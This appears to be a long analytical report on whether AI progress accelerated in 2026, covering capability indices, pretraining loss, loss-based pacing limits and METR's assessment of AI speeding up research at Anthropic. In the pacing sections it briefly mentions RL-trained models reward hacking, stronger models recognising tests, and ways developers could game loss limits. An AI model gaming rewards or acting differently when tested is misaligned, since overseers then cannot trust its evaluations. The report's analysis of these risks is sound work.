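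A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth a year. It lies between METR's earlier figures of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, so it doesn't indicate that growth sped up again in 2026. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, and the previous change of tasks alone moved the doubling time by a month.

METR would need many longer tasks to narrow its intervals, and four human attempts at just one week-long task would take four weeks of skilled work. If METR instead estimates how long the tasks take people, errors in those estimates will carry over into the time horizon.

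### Whether the scale creates the acceleration

Both measures depend on choices about units. The ECI uses a logistic curve by convention, and Lewis points out that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well. Each curve would space the models differently. The choice of curve barely changes the overall picture, since replacing the scores with simple rankings gives almost the same chart, but it makes the size of any single step doubtful.

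Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are a natural unit but an odd measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, those ten weeks would have brought more progress than the entire previous history of computing. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is 1.3 doublings, which seems far more reasonable. Lewis argues that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability could produce an exponential rise in minutes.

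Lewis's more serious objection is that the 2024 acceleration may come from the tests themselves. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their scores rise about 1.5 times as steeply with model capability as scores on older benchmarks, so the same improvement in a model produces a larger rise in its score. METR's tasks have a similar break, where a set of very short tasks gives way to longer ones, and models passed that point at about the time the trend steepened.

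The ECI formula includes steepness to correct for this, but the correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape, which they do only approximately. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizons don't confirm each other, because both have the same flaw. Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive" and suggests building a set of benchmarks with equal steepness, but admits this would be hard.

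Two reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In the post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, including those from failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

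METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. But when they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's curve seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

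Neither reanalysis tests Lewis's explanation for the bend. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration. This is consistent with Lewis's explanation, but equally consistent with training having sped up progress only on certain kinds of task. The artefact Lewis describes could explain part of the speed-up but probably not all of it, because o1 scored nearly 13 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had six months earlier.

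### Small samples

Detecting a trend break requires data from before and after it, and according to the published scores, only six of the 17 record-setting models in Epoch's first analysis came before the break. Some of those scores are very uncertain. The oldest, for DeepMind's Gopher, has an uncertainty interval from 82 to 110, which is wider than all the progress on the index in 2025.

Repeated runs of the same task add little information to METR's data, because a model's results usually match across runs. In about 83% of cases, a model either succeeds on every run of a task or fails on every run, whereas Nguyen and Fithian would have expected 60% if the runs were independent.

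Epoch AI checked how much its result depended on a few models by drawing 2,000 random samples from the record-setters, with some repeated and others left out. A trend line with a bend beat a single straight line in 90% of the samples on one score and about 80% on the other. So the index very probably did start to rise faster, but the estimate of "nearly twice as fast" is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

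### Gains in mathematics and programming

The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning (RL), and developers have worked hard on them. Progress may not have sped up in areas where software can't check the work.

Some of METR's November tasks were of that kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, Newsroom America reported. These results show that models are weak at such work, but determining whether they are improving at it faster than before would take several years of scores on the same tasks.

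The best reply to this objection is that METR has found similar exponential growth in fields other than programming, though with very different time horizons. But similar growth rates don't establish that progress in those fields also sped up in 2024.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. For an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if time horizons double every 3.6 months, AI's performance on real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks.

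A constant delay would leave the growth rate unchanged, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. Four months is a short period, and the comparison uses projected horizons instead of measured ones. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the slope of a benchmark index as the rate at which AI becomes more useful.

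### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

If RL caused the acceleration, the faster pace may not last. Developers used very little compute for RL at first, so they could increase it cheaply. At the rate in Epoch's analysis of GPT-5, tenfold every four months, RL compute would have grown from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months.

After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months instead of four. If every tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same improvement, the gains from increasing it would slow to less than a quarter of their earlier pace. The ECI would fall back towards its old slope, and the steep years would have reflected a large one-time gain.

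On that schedule, the boost from models like o1 should have run out around the middle of 2025. It didn't. The record rose 13 points a year from December 2024 to December 2025 and 15 points a year over the next six months. Those rates are uncertain by several points, since the latest scores have intervals of about three points either way, but a return to 6 points a year would probably have been visible by June 2026. Better methods, better practice problems or stronger base models may have taken over from the initial increase in compute. (Pretraining loss measures only the base models, so it can show a change of pace in a year when the indices don't.)

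The schedule is a guess, however, because developers don't publish how much compute they use for RL. If they increased it tenfold every year instead of tenfold every four months, RL would have needed two years to go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%. The easy gains would then have lasted until about September 2026, which is later than the release of the newest models in Epoch's data.

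## Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

Capability indices combine the effects of every stage of training, and their benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. Pretraining loss reflects only the first stage, and a developer can use the same test text for years. It also shows a far bigger speed-up in 2026 than any of the indices do.

### From a probability to a loss

A pretrained model reads text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate the model's loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss is the average of these values over the whole text. The table applies this calculation to Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", with invented probabilities for two models.

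| Text so far | Next token | Probability, model A | −ln, model A | Probability, model B | −ln, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| Average (loss) | | | 2.70 | | 2.38 |

A correct prediction made with complete certainty adds nothing to the loss, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. As the probability the model gives the right token approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

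Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Model A's perplexity is about 15, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 15 equally likely tokens. Model B's is about 11.

Computer code is more repetitive than conversation, so losses on code are much lower. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%.

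Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats prediction as a form of compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. A loss of 0.69 nats equals one bit per token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to compress text in this way.

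### Why the yearly fall should shrink

Scaling laws usually describe loss with a formula of this kind:

Loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. E is the loss that no model can get below, because some text can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name a programmer will choose for a new variable.

Suppose the floor is 0.5, the loss starts at 1.0 and α is 0.065. If compute grows fivefold a year, the historical rate for the largest training runs, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by about 10% each year. The loss falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second, 0.041 in the third and 0.036 in the fourth. Each fall is smaller than the last, even though compute still grows fivefold every year.

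Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so C can stand for effective compute. For loss to fall along a straight line, effective compute has to grow at a rising rate. For the line to bend downwards, that rate has to rise much more.

### OpenAI's figures for 13 models

OpenAI published the losses of its base models on 22 November 2026. It had tracked these losses privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, the test text was internal code that OpenAI kept out of training. Private code is a good test because a model can't have memorised it from the internet. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

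*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

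Even at the low end, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

The slow line before 2026 is an average over a period when loss fell unevenly. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4o about 0.904. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So most of the early fall came with GPT-4, and a long plateau followed.

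The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. Part of the steep fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached a year or so earlier. If only record lows count, the new progress began with the models after GPT-5.5.

Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI replaced the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one uses fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. Without a correction, this would hide some progress between those two models and make the plateau look too flat. It would not produce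 a steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

Another worry is that developers now train more heavily on code, so loss may improve faster on code than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix for 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The three sets of results correlated strongly. That makes the choice of code less worrying, although OpenAI's models might behave differently.

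### What could have caused the break

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, it had a new model, code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use the computing capacity it had built up for larger runs. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months, so there was time for another scale-up in between.

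The scaling formula gives a rough check on this story. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year, so after two years without a larger pretraining run it would have 16 times as much. Two years of algorithmic progress, at the older estimate of 2.8 times a year, would multiply effective compute by about another eight. If both gains came at once, effective compute would rise about 125-fold. With the floor and exponent from the earlier example, that would lower a loss of 0.90 by about 0.11, close to the fall of about 0.12 that METR's slope implies between February and November.

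The close match is partly luck, because the constants are invented. Exponents between 0.05 and 0.1 give a drop of 0.09 to 0.15. But the calculation shows that two years of ordinary progress, released within nine months, could produce a break of about this size without research speeding up.

gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely true, and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. It has a weak point. OpenAI surely didn't leave all of its better methods unused for two years, because a company can use an efficiency gain to build a cheaper model with the same loss. If OpenAI did that with GPT-4o or GPT-5, the backlog was smaller than the calculation assumes, and something else has to account for the rest.

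One possible explanation is that researchers found more algorithmic improvements per year from late 2025 onwards, perhaps because they had more compute for experiments. Another is that AI assistance helped them find these improvements or get large runs working sooner.

AI assistance probably didn't start the fall. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so the first models on the steep line must have begun training when researchers had only the weaker assistants of 2025. AI assistance more plausibly influenced the later models. The Rupture Brief reports that even in December 2026, Pachocki said models helped researchers turn ideas into working results but did not yet drive a research programme.

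The most useful missing number is each model's training compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Larger runs would explain the break if the old and new models lay on one smooth curve, but better methods would have to explain it if the new models' losses were far below the old models' curve.

OpenAI could distinguish a backlog from faster invention by publishing the date when each method first worked in a small test. It could also train small models with each year's recipe, using the same compute for each. If the gain between recipes was about the same every year, research had not sped up and the methods had reached large models late. Isolating AI's role would take something closer to an experiment, in which some research teams work without AI.

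Later results will also settle part of the question. If the catch-up explanation is right, the backlog will run out and loss will soon fall more slowly again. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI's unreleased internal model had a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with a chart of Anthropic's losses. METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

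One would expect a smaller break in Anthropic's curve if much of OpenAI's break came from catching up after a plateau, since Anthropic had no plateau to recover from. But OpenAI's catching up can't explain a speed-up at Anthropic. If Anthropic's smaller break is real, the two companies probably share some other cause. METR had already ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's recent acceleration in capabilities, so better methods seem the most likely remaining cause.

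The loss values themselves are not comparable, because each company tests on its own code and splits it into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.75. The total loss is 225 in both cases, so the models predict the file equally well, but the second appears much better. Of the two companies, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

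Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion, but the companies' code would still differ. A company with tidy, repetitive code would have lower losses and a lower floor than one with messy code. The slopes aren't strictly comparable either, because a fall of 0.1 is a bigger achievement when the loss is already close to the floor. A shared test set would remedy this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could build one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

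### Why the capability indices show no break

If OpenAI's base models improved so much faster in 2026, its finished models should have improved faster too. But the ECI and METR's MCI show no break in trend at that time.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a note on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem at length. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so a model can score higher with hardly any change in loss. Techkoll summarises the idea as a change over time in the balance between these two sources of progress. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of publication it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

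OpenAI's first reasoning models are strong evidence that capability can rise without a matching fall in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 127 and 142.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 reached 149, again with about the same loss. RL and longer reasoning therefore raised the score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

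An invented example shows how this could hide the break. Suppose that in 2025 OpenAI's models gained 15 index points, 14 from better use of output tokens and 1 from better base models. In 2026 the gain from base models rises sevenfold, to 7 points, but the gain from output tokens falls to 8, so the total is still 15.

This requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, which looks like a suspicious coincidence. It would be less suspicious if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from RL to pretraining, or if the easy gains from RL were running out.

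The indices may also be too imprecise to show the change yet. If the gain from output tokens had stayed at 14 points a year, the total gain would have risen from 15 to 21 points a year. Over nine months, that adds only 4.5 points, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the newest ECI scores. Still, those scores show no sign of such a rise.

The open-weight models in Ivanov's analysis allow a rough split between the two sources. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores still rose 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress did not depend on lower loss. The split could be quite different for OpenAI and Anthropic, but measuring pace by loss alone would probably miss a large part of the progress.

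### A limit set by loss

Pachocki published the data partly to support his proposal for pacing, in which developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

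He did not name a value for the first limit but expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. He also expects stronger models to recognise more often when they are being tested, which would make the tests less informative.

Loss is useful for this purpose because it is a single number, doesn't saturate as a benchmark does, and works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research. A developer can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, so it could know before training whether a model was likely to cross the limit.

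Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, and a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. Loss also doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how far below 0.68 it can fall.

Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he doubts that a limit on loss would be enough. Large-scale RL brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss, so a developer could keep making stronger models without crossing the limit. The limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". RL can encourage reward hacking, so the resulting models could be harder to trust at the same level of capability.

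Kaplan is also concerned that pretraining loss could be gamed. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable.

A developer could do the same thing less noticeably by training a model to waste 10% of its probability on tokens that never appear. The probability of every correct token would fall by a tenth, raising the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That would hide eight months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate, and the developer could undo it after the test by ignoring the useless tokens. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to see whether its loss drops suddenly. Kaplan suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter gaming, and proposes placing outside evaluators within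 the companies.

A cap would also leave developers free to keep inventing better training methods. If effective compute could have grown twelvefold during a one-year cap, a company that broke the cap or waited for it to end could recover much of the delayed progress in its next run. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and help a rival catch up. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on compute because they slow the research as well as the training runs.

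Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on pretraining loss, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think even a temporary delay is worthwhile and that companies could add rules for RL and algorithms later. But they find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for RL alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could build stronger systems despite the limit.

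Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of how much a cap could slow progress. If progress at a fixed loss continued at 52% of the usual rate, even a cap that stopped all improvement in pretraining would only about halve the pace. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would move people and compute from pretraining to RL.

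## How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI assistance is one possible reason for the faster progress in 2026. It could matter more than the others because each better model may speed up work on the next.

### When the loop compounds

Suppose researchers are improving algorithmic efficiency with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of compute. Each time efficiency doubles, better models make the research faster, but the easiest ideas are gone and the next doubling takes more work:

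Time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (increase in work needed ÷ increase in research speed)

In the invented cases below, each doubling takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before.

| Case | Increase in research speed per doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The loop compounds | 1.5 times | 12, 10.4, 9.0, 7.8, 6.8 |
| The loop fizzles out | 1.15 times | 12, 13.6, 15.3, 17.3, 19.6 |
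| Compute runs short after the third doubling | 1.5 times, then 1.15 times | 12, 10.4, 9.0, 10.2, 11.5 |

AI makes research faster in all three cases. In the second case, research is about 1.7 times as fast after four doublings, but the fifth doubling takes 2.9 times as much work as the first, so progress still slows.

The third case starts like the first and ends like the second. Scarce compute can cause this because AI speeds up some steps of research more than others. If a researcher spends one day programming an experiment that then runs for four days, programming ten times as fast cuts the total from 5 days to 4.1. Even instant programming would save only a fifth of the time. The researcher could run many experiments at once, but that takes more chips.

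Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general version of this model. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is how strongly existing efficiency affects the discovery of new improvements, b is how strongly model capability affects that discovery, and c is how strongly efficiency affects capability. The total is about 1.2 in the first case above and 0.8 in the second. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a alone is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

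AI companies are adding staff and compute, so their progress can accelerate even when the total is below 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that more people working in parallel with better shared tools can outweigh the rising difficulty of each improvement. A speed-up at one company therefore doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated the loop's current strength. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point raises it by about 9%. If the index rises 15 points a year, productivity would grow 3.6-fold a year at 9% per point and 8.1-fold at 15%. By this estimate, the loop is well below the threshold, though it seems to be getting stronger.

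Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the estimate "very loose" in a METR note with the same title. They list several things that could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a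 job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily graded results. AP (2026) left out that restriction and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

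The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

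A rate of 1.9 means that in the year after October 2025, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in nearly two years at the old pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumptions about difficulty produced the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the published scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration.

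METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and dated each model to the day when most of the company's employees could use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these internal models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. It may also explain part of the difference from the public ECI, which shows no second speed-up in 2026.

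Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a while before late 2025, so using that period as the baseline could overstate the acceleration. Suppose its index rose by 10 points a year in that period but normally rose by 13. A later rise of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the baseline but only about 1.5 times the normal pace.

The lower figure of 1.4 may reflect the same problem. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores did understate its progress, 1.4 is probably closer to the real acceleration.

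### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of AI progress has risen from 1 to 2, it would be 1.2 without AI's contribution, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The factor would be 1.2 if the overall pace were 1.3, and 2.1 if it were 3. These figures exclude any help AI already gave before October 2025.

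METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's employees disagreed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

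Compute for experiments is another possible cause of faster progress. Tadepalli argues that R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, which covers only training compute. It may not be possible to divide the credit cleanly between AI and extra chips, because an idea that needs both an AI-written program and a thousand extra chips would fail if either were missing.

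AI currently speeds up AI research mainly by helping people. METR reports that AI working alone could not yet make major advances in the core work of training models, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

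Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

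The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can see the range of results from AECI, but they have much less information about the 80% figure. They can't examine the evidence behind the finding about bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting what comes next. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

The hidden evidence might not settle the question, because METR found several plausible interpretations for much of it and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. But METR saw far more than the AECI scores and still estimated about 2, which is some reason to doubt the lowest values in the published range.

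METR also could not verify how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July version. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause.

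Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

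Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

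METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was warning in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks it already has. That is reasonable, because METR's central estimate is about double its baseline rate and the policy requires only a plausible link to AI. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, while METR's is the average over 19 months that included a slow stretch. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above that average, double METR's baseline is only about 1.7 times the policy's.

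### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

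A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors.

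The two statements are easier to reconcile if Kavukcuoglu was using "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Whitfill and Cunningham point out that some people use the term for any feedback from models to research, while others require full autonomy or growth faster than exponential. AI assistance might play a major part in improving Google's models and still only offset the increasing difficulty of the work. Google had also begun to release models more often, but that doesn't by itself mean that research is faster.

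Something may also have changed after the October report. But the report contained measurements, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for a speed-up, so the steady index is the better evidence about Google up to October. Like most of the evidence about Anthropic, the index comes from the company itself.

If AI tools caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, Google should also gain from similar tools. Anthropic may have gained more because it uses its models more extensively or has better ones for this work. Or a slow baseline, new staff and extra experiments may explain more of its acceleration than METR believes. A similar outside assessment at Google would help distinguish these explanations.

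### Why self-reports and timings mislead

METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, shows that self-reports of AI speedup can be wrong. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

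That result is now largely out of date, because coding agents have improved enormously. In new data that METR (2026) reported in February, tasks took about 18% less time with AI for programmers returning from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because its method no longer worked well.

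One problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% held back some tasks so that METR couldn't assign them to the group without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60. If the programmer holds back the five tasks where AI helps, the trial will show no gain.

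Another problem was how to time the work when one person runs several agents at once. An agent might take an hour to do a task while its user spends ten minutes instructing it and checking the result. If the task would take an hour by hand, AI has saved 50 minutes if only the user's time is counted, but nothing if the agent's time is used instead.

Staff surveys can overstate the speedup because people can easily overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An employee may also do a task 12 times as fast but only bother with it because AI has made it quick. If that task adds little to the next model, the speedup hardly affects progress.

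Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain from AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. According to the post, a gain that large was very unlikely for the models of the time. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

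Lines of code are also a poor measure of the speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled individual researchers' output.

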